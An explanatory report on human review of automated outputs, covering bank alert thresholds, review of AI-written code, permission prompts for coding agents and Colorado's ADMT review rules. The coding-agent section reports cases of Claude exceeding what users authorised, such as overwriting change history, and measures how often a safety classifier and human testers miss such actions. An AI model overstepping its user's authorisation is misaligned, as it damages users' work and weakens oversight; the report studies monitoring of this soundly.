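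The managers who kept costs flat had little reason to expect this. In 2013 TD had paid $37.5 million for failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity connected with a Ponzi scheme. Anyone who expected a similar fine for another failure could have concluded that a proper programme would cost more, though neither government document shows anyone at TD making this calculation. By the time of the guilty plea, the bank had removed the officer who ran the US programme.

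Other people bore some of the losses. FinCEN links human trafficking and drug money to payments that TD failed to report in time. TD also left Sze's name out of more than 500 cash reports, so investigators wasted time on the wrong people. Shareholders say they lost money too. An Ontario court has certified a class action over an alleged $30 billion fall in the group's market value, according to HeadTopics' *Ontario court certifies class-action lawsuit against TD Bank over anti-money laundering failures*. The defendants deny the claims. Price (2026) reports in *TD Bank Must Face Bulk Of Investors' AML Penalties Suit* that a New York judge allowed most of a similar case to go ahead in October 2026. None of these losses would have appeared in the anti-money-laundering department's budget while it was deciding which rules to add.

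### Most alerts lead nowhere

TD's managers were right that a bank can raise too many alerts. A consultant told them in 2019 that outdated settings were producing so many alerts that analysts struggled to concentrate on risky customers. TD was therefore wasting analysts' time on some payments while ignoring most others.

A case against U.S. Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, gives an idea of how many alerts lead to no report. The bank had capped its alerts at the number its staff could handle, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2018). When it later reviewed six months of transactions without the caps, it found 24,179 additional alerts, which led to 2,121 reports. If each report came from a single alert, roughly 91% of the alerts were false. The true share would be lower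 if some reports covered several alerts. The figure covers only alerts that one bank's caps had suppressed, so it isn't a rate for the whole industry.

If an alert takes half an hour to check, each of these reports took nearly six hours of analysts' time. That seems reasonable for a lead on a possible crime. If U.S. Bank had lowered its thresholds until only one alert in 200 led to a report, each report would have taken 100 hours, and the analysts could probably have done more good by investigating customers they already suspected more thoroughly. Some limit on alerts is therefore sensible, but U.S. Bank based its limit on how many analysts it had.

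### Testing below the line

A bank can check whether a threshold is too high by having analysts investigate a sample of cases that fell just below it, as if the software had raised an alert. Banks call this below-the-line testing. Suppose 2,000 cases a month fall just below a threshold, and analysts investigate 300 of them. If none of the 300 deserves a report, probably under 1% of the 2,000 do, so the bank misses at most about 20 reports a month and saves 1,000 hours of work. If 27 of the 300 deserve one, the bank misses about 180 reports a month to save the same 1,000 hours. The team is the same size in both scenarios, so the bank can't use team size to judge whether the threshold is right.

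U.S. Bank ran such tests and found that it should have reported between 25% and 80% of the transactions it sampled. These rates far exceed the 9% from the later review, perhaps because the tests covered a few cases close to the limit. Employees asked for more staff and lower thresholds. The bank stopped the tests instead and hid the link between alerts and staffing from its regulator. Its parent company paid $528 million, and FinCEN later penalised an executive for ignoring warnings about the caps.

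After U.S. Bank's settlement in February 2018, TD's US compliance chief told an oversight committee that TD tested below each of its thresholds, unlike U.S. Bank, which had stopped doing so. In fact, TD had effectively stopped too, because of "competing priorities and limited resources", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Between 2018 and 2022, it tested one of its roughly 40 scenarios.

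Bank of America, the country's second-largest bank, is a more recent example. In October 2026 it admitted the violations described in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), and the authorities imposed more than $1.21 billion in penalties, a small part of them for sanctions breaches. According to The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's own checks had repeatedly found reportable cases below its thresholds. But when it recalibrated its software in 2021, it described the aim as "case load reduction" and allowed for a "permissible" loss of reports.

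Any threshold will miss some cases, so a bank can reasonably accept some misses, but it needs to decide beforehand how many. Bank of America had no objective limit for most of the period. When it finally lowered its thresholds, it found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). It expected to have 16,000 more investigations a month and to need 750 more people, which works out at about one investigation per person per working day. The bank says it has invested billions of dollars in technology and is far along with the remaining work.

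More elaborate software can have the same problem. Merrill, Bank of America's brokerage arm, used a system that grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Merrill investigated only groups that scored 20 or more, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*. It accepted the SEC fine without admitting or denying wrongdoing. A score can rank cases better than a dollar amount, but somebody still has to look at a few groups that score below 20.

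Below-the-line testing finds only cases that a rule nearly caught. No rule covered TD's domestic transfers, so there was no threshold to test below. A bank must also list every type of transaction it handles and confirm, with real data, which rules apply to each. TD's annual reviews of its coverage wrongly stated for years that its software monitored these transfers, because nobody had checked. If a high share of investigations begin with a subpoena or a tip from another bank, the bank's own rules are probably missing too much.

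### TD after the guilty plea

TD nearly doubled its anti-money-laundering staff in the six months to May 2024 and began introducing its new monitoring system that August. Its settlement also required it to pay for an outside monitor, and in February 2025 the authorities chose the consulting firm Guidepost Solutions, according to PYMNTS's *TD Bank Says Guidepost Solutions Will Oversee AML Compliance Remediation Efforts*. At the time, TD expected to finish most of its planned changes by the end of 2025 and to make some more in 2026. HeadTopics' *TD Bank Targets 2027 U.S. Compliance Completion Amid Cost Cuts* reports that its chief executive now expects to finish in 2027. The bank spent $561 million on this work in 2026 and expects to spend $350 million to $400 million next year. Some of that drop is to be expected as one-off projects end, but TD will need to keep paying for analysts and for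 tests of its thresholds after the monitor leaves.

FinCEN has reduced some of the paperwork. Gibson Dunn's *2025 Year-End Developments in Anti-Money Laundering* describes guidance confirming that banks need not separately review a customer's continuing activity after filing a report, or document a decision not to file one. This should free analysts for more useful work. But it also makes closing a case easier than reporting it, much as the Home Office's tool makes accepting a recommendation easier than rejecting it. And if a bank doesn't record why it closed cases, it will find it harder to check later whether its analysts closed the right ones. A bank could avoid most of this problem by recording reasons for a random sample of closed cases. FinCEN still imposes large penalties. In March 2026, seven months before the Bank of America case, it fined the brokerage Canaccord Genuity $80 million,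 according to Gibson Dunn's *Mid-Year Developments in Anti-Money Laundering in 2026*.

AI could do more than any of this to ease the limit on how many alerts a bank can check. If software can close obvious false alerts or draft case files for investigators, the same staff can handle more alerts. TD credits AI and automation with about a quarter of the amount by which it beat a group-wide savings target in 2026, but that figure doesn't measure whether AI closes the right alerts. There is little public evidence on this, but a bank could produce its own by auditing a random sample of the alerts that the AI had closed, as a screening programme can do with scans that had only one reader. If the AI did well, the bank would have to choose between cutting staff and lowering its thresholds, and below-the-line tests would show how many reports it would give up by cutting staff.

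## Reviewing AI-written code and approving the actions of AI agents

TD Bank's managers kept their analysts' workload down by leaving most payments unmonitored. Many software companies rule out skipping checks in this way by requiring a second engineer to approve every change to their code. When AI makes code faster to write, these reviewers therefore have more to read.

### Two kinds of approval

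An engineer who wants to change a program submits a pull request, which shows the lines to be added and removed. In code review, a second engineer reads the change, comments on it, and either approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, the first engineer merges it into the shared code. Reviewers look for bugs and security flaws, and check whether a colleague could understand the code a year later.

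A coding agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally showed a permission prompt before most such steps, and the user clicked to allow or refuse each one. These prompts let the user stop a single step, such as deleting a folder, that may do damage long before anyone reviews the finished code.

### Forty-five times the code

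In an October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The average amount of code per engineer per day in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

Research from before AI coding tools suggests how long it takes to read code properly. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, found that people who reviewed at most about 200 lines an hour caught more than half of the defects. A 2006 study by SmartBear, a review-software company, covered some 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they read faster than about 450 lines an hour or when a change exceeded a few hundred lines.

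Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines a day in 2024. At 200 lines an hour, a colleague could read them in half an hour. Forty-five times as much code per engineer is 4,500 lines a day, which would take 22.5 hours to read. A colleague who still had only half an hour would have to read two and a half lines per second. Hiring doesn't help, because each new engineer adds as much code to read as each existing one does. The engineer who submits the change may also need to read it now, since Claude wrote it.

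Lines of code are an imperfect measure, though. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a "contribution" or specify how much of the code goes into use without human editing. Some of the lines may be throwaway scripts or files that a program generated, which nobody needs to read closely. If only a fifth of the 4,500 lines needed proper reading, reviewing them would still take four and a half hours a day.

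In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had put the typical engineer's output in the second quarter at eight times the 2024 level, measured by lines of code merged, and warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. But even lines that add nothing to productivity take time to read. At eight times the output, the reading in the example takes four hours a day, which is possible but leaves only half the day for everything else. Anthropic wrote at the time that human code review had become a new bottleneck. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

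### Reviews with fewer comments

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-sharing website GitHub. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Reviewers still looked at about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, the same share as before. But by June 2026 they were leaving only 46% as many comments on these changes as in early 2024, and 36% as many on changes with traces of AI.

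Hurried reading probably partly explains the drop in comments, because each contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code. Comments on "non-AI" changes also fell, but that doesn't count against this explanation, because the study could detect only some uses of AI. Better code would also attract fewer comments, and so would code that an AI had already checked.

Changes with traces of AI were also less likely to get any review, typically by about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people caused it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%.

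*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports more encouraging results for the typical project. The share of agents' changes merged without review fell from over half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the figure of about 14% for people's changes. Projects still merged agents' changes faster than people's in every month studied, perhaps because agents got simpler tasks. A manager who tracked only whether reviews took place would have found little to worry about in either study and would have missed the fall in comments.

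Data from inside companies come mostly from vendors. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, on more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more changes, and the average change was 154% larger, which together imply about five times as much code. Review time rose by 91%. If that is the time per change, reviewers spent about a quarter less time on each line, and even less if the figure includes time spent waiting for a reviewer. Bug counts rose by 9%, far less than the 98% rise in changes, so these data don't show that quality collapsed, although some bugs take months to appear.

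### Approval fatigue

Permission prompts create a similar problem on a smaller scale, because an agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Users were not necessarily careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless.

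However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks. Many of these rejections probably happen because the user wanted something else, not because the plan was dangerous. But they show that users readily disagree with Claude when they understand the question and care about the answer.

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

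| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 89%. If the testers had also checked everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped only six more commands. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. People who click quickly also get through more prompts, so habit may not explain the whole drop.

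The testers were working on somebody else's project and had nothing to lose, so engineers working on their own systems might do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because agents that don't stop to ask get more done. Its evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work, which would make it look less effective than it is.

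By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had already written standing rules that let it run practically any command without an approval prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. An employer that relies on staff to approve each action should therefore check staff settings first.

### Asking less often

Limiting what an agent can access can reduce the number of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude can change files only in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. Within those limits, it works without asking for permission. In Anthropic's own use, this cut prompts by 84%. With that reduction, an engineer who used to get 200 prompts a day would get 32, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would take 16 minutes instead of 100.

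A sandbox makes an agent less convenient to use, because somebody has to adjust it whenever the agent needs a new tool or server. It also does little to protect what is inside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read, and that one with write access to the project can still alter the code.

Another approach is to approve low-risk actions automatically. In Claude Code's "auto mode", reading and searching files needs no approval. Neither do edits inside the project folder, since people can review and undo them later. Most other actions, such as running commands or fetching web pages, go to its classifier. This is a sensible division, but it relies on code review to catch bad edits, and reviewers are already short of time. A company that drops approval prompts because it has code review can't then justify cutting back on code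 review by saying that someone was supervising the agent.

The classifier also makes mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff, which does little harm because Claude usually finds another way. More seriously, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the record of earlier changes. The user could confirm or refuse in a second, so it is worth asking, even if the classifier is better than the user at detecting dangerous commands.

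Auto mode keeps some prompts for such cases. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but switches it off for work that affects other people. When Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him, he checks each review.

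If an agent asks for approval only before consequential actions, people lose the chance, however small, to notice something wrong in a routine one. Somebody also has to decide in advance which actions are consequential. A company could test that decision by having an engineer examine a random sample of the actions that went ahead without a prompt, much as a bank tests transactions below its alert thresholds.

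### Smaller changes and named owners

The most common rule for code review is to keep changes small. Small changes are easier to understand, but they don't seem to make the code better. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) gives figures from an AI reviewer that the company uses on its own code. The reviewer found an average of 7.5 problems in changes of more than 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines. That is at most 0.75 problems per 100 lines in the large changes and at least one per 100 in the small ones. If large changes generally have fewer problems per line, some of the drop in detection that the Cisco study found may not have been caused by tired reviewers.

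Limiting the size of each change also doesn't limit the total amount of code to review. An agent can split 2,000 lines into ten changes within minutes, but the reviewer still has to read all 2,000 lines and must also work out how the ten changes fit together. A company could instead cap the number of unreviewed changes each engineer can have open. With a cap of five, an engineer with five changes waiting would have to get one through review before submitting a sixth, and might review a colleague's in the meantime. Some software teams already limit unfinished work this way. The cap would sacrifice some of the speed that AI provides, and people running many agents at once would notice this most.

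Many companies also name a code owner for each part of a program, who must approve any change to it. Anthropic's training material keeps this rule even where AI both writes and reviews the code. Claude may respond to comments and fix failed tests by itself, but the code owner must still approve the change. Owners know the reasons behind the code, which aren't always written down, much as Allegheny County's screeners knew what callers had told them. But every change to a part goes to the same person, so parts that change often need several owners.

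### The disputed sign-off at Amazon

A stricter rule is to require a senior engineer's approval for risky changes. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule for AI-assisted changes in March 2026 (Rogelberg, 2026), though the company denies it. Its shopping site had suffered four serious incidents in a week, one of which locked customers out of the checkout for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before a meeting about them.

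Amazon denied that it had introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki.

Amazon seems to have tightened its rules for critical systems. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes internal documents about a temporary programme of "controlled friction" for changes to roughly 335 systems, including ordering and payments. Amazon's denial could still be accurate if the programme applied to every change to those systems, with or without AI.

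A rule based on the system at risk also makes more sense than one based on who or what wrote the code. Where AI writes 90% of the code, a rule for AI-assisted changes would cover nearly every change, and senior engineers would soon approve them in batches, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did with claims. Such a rule would not have stopped the engineer who followed the wiki's advice either.

Suppose ten engineers each submit three changes a day, and a senior colleague needs ten minutes to approve each one. Approving all 30 takes five hours. If one in ten affects payments or another critical system, approving only those takes half an hour. Amazon had laid off about 30,000 corporate workers between October and January, and according to Roytburg the first 14,000 were mostly middle managers. There is no evidence that the cuts caused the outages, but a company that requires senior approval needs enough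 senior people with time to give it.

The rule must also specify who may approve, because a colleague with the same deadline as the author has little reason to look for problems. After a disruption to a single service, Amazon's cloud division introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to live systems. The Stack noted that the company hadn't explained who counts as a peer.

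### When an AI reads first

Anthropic now has AI review nearly every change to its code before a person approves it. Several agents look for bugs, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, the same as nine to fifteen minutes of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour. The share of changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% before the company introduced the system to 54% by March 2026. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. In one case it found that a one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would have missed the problem.

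Anthropic also calculated that AI review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website. Those bugs had got past the company's checks at the time, so AI review would have been an improvement. But it would have missed the other two-thirds, so a reviewer can't assume a change is safe just because the AI found nothing wrong with it.

The AI cannot approve a change, so formally it only directs the attention of the person who can. In practice, a reviewer who sees that the AI found nothing has less reason to read the code, just as the German radiologists spent less time on scans that their software had tagged as normal. Suppose reviewers alone catch half of all bugs, the AI catches a third, and whether one misses a bug is unrelated to whether the other does. Together they catch two-thirds. If reviewers relax and catch only a quarter, the total falls to half,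 the same as reviewers caught without the AI. If they stop reading the code altogether, it falls to a third.

This trade-off changes as the AI improves. An AI that caught 60% of bugs would do better alone than the reviewers did, so a company could reasonably let it approve low-risk changes. Reviewers who still read carefully would raise the total to 80%, so their time would be best spent on changes where a bug could do the most damage.

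Anthropic's published figures don't show whether its engineers read code more or less carefully than before. The fall in comments on GitHub is consistent with AI review replacing human attention, but the study doesn't separate projects that use AI reviewers from those that don't. A company could test for this by withholding the AI's comments on a random few percent of changes until the human reviewer had finished. If reviewers found far fewer problems in those changes than they used to, they would be relying on the AI to read the code for them.

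Some settings make the AI more likely to direct reviewers' attention well. Anthropic's training material recommends capping the number of minor comments and leaving out generated files and anything automatic tests already check. When a review finds the same mistake a second time, the team adds a correction to the AI's instructions so that the AI catches it from then on. The AI could also point out which 200 lines of a 2,000-line change affect payments. A reviewer with one hour could then read those lines at the speed Kemerer and Paulk found effective, instead of skimming everything.

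People could also review the plan before the agent writes any code. A one-page plan takes a few minutes to read, no matter how much code it leads to, and users evidently read plans, since they reject 39% of them. Reviewing the plan catches a badly chosen goal or method while it is still easy to change. It doesn't catch mistakes in carrying out a good plan, so a person or an AI reviewer still has to check the code.

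## Colorado's rules on when human review counts

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will give employers, landlords and lenders less freedom over how they review what software recommends about people. The governor signed the law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It replaces a broader AI law from 2024 that never took effect. The Colorado Department of Law, the attorney general's office, published draft rules under the new law in August, revised them in October and adopted a final version on 19 November.

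The law covers automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which is software that uses personal data to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or similar output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It applies to decisions about education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, health care and essential public services, according to the official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

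The law has large exceptions. The Department says that it doesn't apply to state and local governments, so it wouldn't cover a child protection hotline like Allegheny County's. Mondaq's *Colorado's Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) adds that the law excludes fraud prevention and generally exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. It therefore probably wouldn't cover a health insurer such as Cigna either. Hiring is the clearest example of what the law does cover.

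If software's output "materially influenced" a decision and the result is bad for the person concerned, Colorado requires the company to explain the software's role and offer a "meaningful human review" afterwards. A careful human review before the decision can free the company from both duties, because the software's output may then not count as having materially influenced the result.

### When a score counts as an influence

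Under the law, an output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Mondaq's *Colorado's Proposed ADMT Rules* (2026) notes that trivial and clerical uses don't count. Influence is hard to prove. A manager who sees a low score and rejects the candidate may believe that the score made no difference, and the candidate has no way to show that it did.

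The adopted rules presume that a tool's output influenced the decision unless the company shows otherwise. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiting newsletter that quotes the adopted text, says the presumption covers any rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person that the employer reviewed before or during the decision. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado's New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) adds that a tool may also count if the employer used it to filter or narrow the information the decision-maker considered.

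To rebut the presumption, the employer needs evidence about the person who made the decision. That person should have independently reviewed or analysed "substantial information, other than the ADMT output", with the time reasonably necessary to do so, the authority to conduct their own review, and expertise in the subject. A decision that went against the output is further evidence. Under the October draft, it also mattered whether a company told staff in its internal materials to treat the output as authoritative. A target like UnitedHealth's alleged 1% margin would presumably count against the company.

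The condition that reviewers have enough time makes caseload a legal matter, which the California and Arizona laws on medical reviewers don't do. The rules that Staney quotes don't specify a number of minutes, but an employer can hardly claim that a recruiter had enough time if each application takes ten minutes to read and the recruiter had two. Most employers already have the records needed to check whether reviewers had enough time.

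### The hiring example, both ways

In one example in the adopted rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption still applies because the manager saw the score during the decision, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review, such as interview notes and comments on the work samples.

If the manager instead hires the top candidate on a ranked list without looking at anything else, nothing rebuts the presumption, even though the manager had the authority to choose somebody else.

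Many real cases fall between these two. Suppose that 400 people apply, software ranks them, and the manager spends an hour with each of the top ten. The manager can prove ten hours of independent work, but nobody looked at anything except the rank of the applicant in 250th place. Barnes & Thornburg describe a similar case and conclude that the rankings may have materially influenced the outcome. This seems right, since the people who need protection are those who were turned down. An employer that wants to rebut the presumption should keep evidence about both them and the person it hired.

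Reading all 400 applications for five minutes each would take 33 hours. If the employer instead accepts that the tool is covered, it must notify the rejected applicants and review the cases of those who ask. If 5% ask, which is the share of patients that Cigna expected to appeal, the employer has 20 reviews to do, which take ten hours at half an hour each. Many employers will probably choose this option, so the presumption may lead to more notices and later reviews instead of more careful first decisions. Applicants would still benefit from learning what the software did, but a person would read only the applications of those who asked.

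### Arguments over the presumption

Both drafts applied the presumption only when the decision matched the output. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Jordan Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, objected that this confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw argued that the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer reached the same conclusion as the system on independent grounds, and that companies would lose their incentive to have people review decisions.

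Agreement is weak evidence of influence. If a tool and a careful manager are each right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no choice, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree in 82% of cases even if the manager never sees the output. The adopted text appears to have dropped the matching condition, so seeing the score is now enough to trigger the presumption of influence. This change stops treating agreement as a sign of influence, but it also broadens the presumption, which the Chamber is unlikely to have wanted.

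However, the presumption mainly settles who must produce evidence, and the employer has the interview notes and the calendars. It doesn't mean that the employer did anything wrong, let alone discriminated. Crenshaw's stronger point is that an employer that expects to be covered anyway has less reason to pay for a thorough first review, as the example of the 400 applicants shows.

In an earlier submission, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) asked the Department to consider whether reviewers have the practical ability and authority to override an output, not how often they do so. This is partly right, because a low override rate can mean that the tool is good. But Robodebt's staff had the authority to override their system, and many still didn't review its debt notices properly. Authority alone therefore doesn't show that reviewers examine outputs properly, so evidence about their time and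 independent analysis is also needed.

The Department will have to be careful with evidence of disagreement for the same reason. If an employer rejected a candidate whom the software recommended, the recommendation didn't cause that rejection. But a general record of disagreements doesn't prove that reviewers read every case, because an employer could create one by overturning a few recommendations at random.

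Two other trade groups wanted a higher threshold for material influence. The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, pointed out that Colorado's threshold, "more than a minor factor", is much lower than California's. CCIA (2026) warned that ambiguities in the law could discourage innovation and disrupt routine business. SIFMA (2026), which represents the securities industry, argued that using software to pick out cases for human review shouldn't count as influencing the human decision.

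Whether SIFMA is right depends on what happens to the cases that the software doesn't pick for staff to review. If a lender approves those automatically and sends doubtful cases to staff, the sorting does applicants little harm. But if the lender refuses them automatically, the sorting determines the outcome for those applicants.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, supported the law's definition of material influence. In its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026), EPIC asked the Department to make clear that a company can't avoid the law by having a person act as a final "rubber stamp". The adopted rules seem to achieve this, because someone who only signs has no independent analysis to show.

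### What the later review involves

Under Colorado's adopted rules, a company has 30 days after an unfavourable decision to tell the person what role the software played. If the person asks for a human review, the company must confirm the request within 10 days and finish the review within 45.

These deadlines are slow for a job applicant. If the notice arrives on day 30 and the applicant replies at once, the result may not come until day 75, by which time someone else will probably have the job. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required companies to suspend the original decision during the review "where possible". In *Comment on Colorado ADMT* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber objected that this could disrupt lending, letting and hiring. The concern is reasonable for hiring,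 where a suspension might mean keeping a job open for weeks because one of several hundred applicants asked for a review. But a suspension could keep a tenant from losing their home when a landlord has refused to renew the lease, and the landlord would usually lose little by waiting.

The law requires the reviewer to have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, as Duane Morris' *Colorado's Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026) explains. The August draft of the rules added that the reviewer should not have made the original decision or be a subordinate of the person who did, "whenever feasible". The reviewer would need training in objective decision-making, the information the software had considered, and the subject itself. Senior managers could not steer the result, and the company would have to protect the reviewer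 from retaliation.

The October draft kept the protection of reviewers from steering and retaliation. It also allowed a company to use an outside reviewer if the contract prevented the company from influencing individual decisions. Both provisions would help reviewers who fear their supervisors, as Polish job-centre clerks reportedly did. But protection from retaliation is hard to enforce when a manager can give a reviewer's contract to someone more agreeable.

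Crenshaw asked the Department to remove the independence requirement, arguing that small firms and specialised fields have few qualified people and that the law requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override. According to the August draft, the law also requires the reviewer to consider relevant, available primary evidence, so Crenshaw's description is incomplete. The words "whenever feasible" already made some allowance for small firms. A shop with two managers could have each review the other's decisions, and a shop with one could pay an outsider to do the review.

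The Chamber had a stronger case in objecting to a sentence in the August draft which said that a full reversal of the original decision "indicates that human review was meaningful". A reviewer can reverse a decision carelessly or confirm it after hours of work. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that witnesses at the public hearing on 26 October were still asking whether the Department would judge reviews by their quality or by whether they changed the outcome.

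The August draft's requirements for records are a better test. A company would have to record who reviewed the decision, when, and what evidence was available. The reviewer would have to justify the result in writing whether they confirmed or overrode the decision, which avoids the imbalance in the Home Office's tool. Timestamps would also show if a reviewer had handled fifty cases in ten seconds. Crenshaw worried that such detailed records would be used against companies in lawsuits. They might be, but without them a regulator would have little evidence of a review beyond a signature.

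### Checking the software or the case

The August draft let reviewers choose between kinds of review. In one example, a property company's software predicts that a tenant won't pay rent, and the company decides not to renew the lease. The software counted several violations of the rental agreement but had no record that the tenant had been cleared of some of them. Running the software again would give the same prediction, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

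In another example, a shop's software refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer finds that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score was below the minimum. The reviewer can then confirm the refusal without examining the underlying evidence.

This is reasonable if the shop has deliberately chosen a fixed minimum and would apply it to anyone. But it is a review of the software, not of the customer's case. The August draft also defined a meaningful review as one that could change the outcome, and checking the software could change the outcome only if the software had malfunctioned. An employer that relied on this example could answer every rejected applicant by confirming that its ranking tool was working as intended. Applicants would be better protected if the Department limited this kind of review to fixed criteria that a company can state in a sentence,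 such as a minimum credit score.

### The ban on AI assistance

According to Staney, the adopted rules also say that AI "may not assist" in the later review. The October draft allowed tools that only summarise, organise or translate information. Such tools may still be allowed, because the law doesn't count them as ADMT.

Crenshaw called the August version of the ban a blanket prohibition that could make reviews extremely slow and costly for companies with thousands of unfavourable decisions. The best argument for the ban is that a reviewer who sees a second machine's recommendation may defer to it as readily as the first decision-maker deferred to the original. The heart-sound trial suggests that this could still happen even if reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing the recommendation.

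However, the ban will probably sacrifice more accuracy as AI improves. Software that searched a long file for evidence against the original decision could help a reviewer without recommending a result, much as arguments on both sides helped people in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. A narrower rule could ban new scores and recommendations but allow software to find evidence that the reviewer then checks. The ban is also one-sided, since an applicant can have a chatbot write the request.

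### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

A company must offer the later review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft listed what to weigh:

- the type of review needed
- how much harm the decision does, and whether it can be reversed
- how useful the available evidence would be
- the company's size and capacity
- the cost and technical feasibility of the review
- the availability of qualified reviewers

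National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted factors include harm, cost, feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. No single factor was to be decisive. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must give specific evidence for its refusal.

Both drafts also presumed that a review was commercially reasonable when a decision caused "a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need". The October draft gave food, shelter and required medical care as examples. A company could rebut this presumption by showing that a review was technically or financially impossible, or that it couldn't change the outcome.

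The argument for the limit is that it directs reviewers' time to serious harm. Suppose that 5% of refusals are wrong, a reviewer corrects 60% of those and never spoils a correct decision, and a review costs $40. On average, each review prevents 3% of the harm that a wrong refusal would do. If wrongly losing a flat costs the applicant $5,000, the review is worth $150. If wrongly missing out on a store card costs $100, it is worth $3. A company that had to review both equally would spend most of its time on whichever kind of request was more common. Crenshaw argued that the phrase should remain a meaningful limit and not merely decide who has the burden of proof. Otherwise, a firm with five employees might stop using helpful software because it couldn't afford the reviews.

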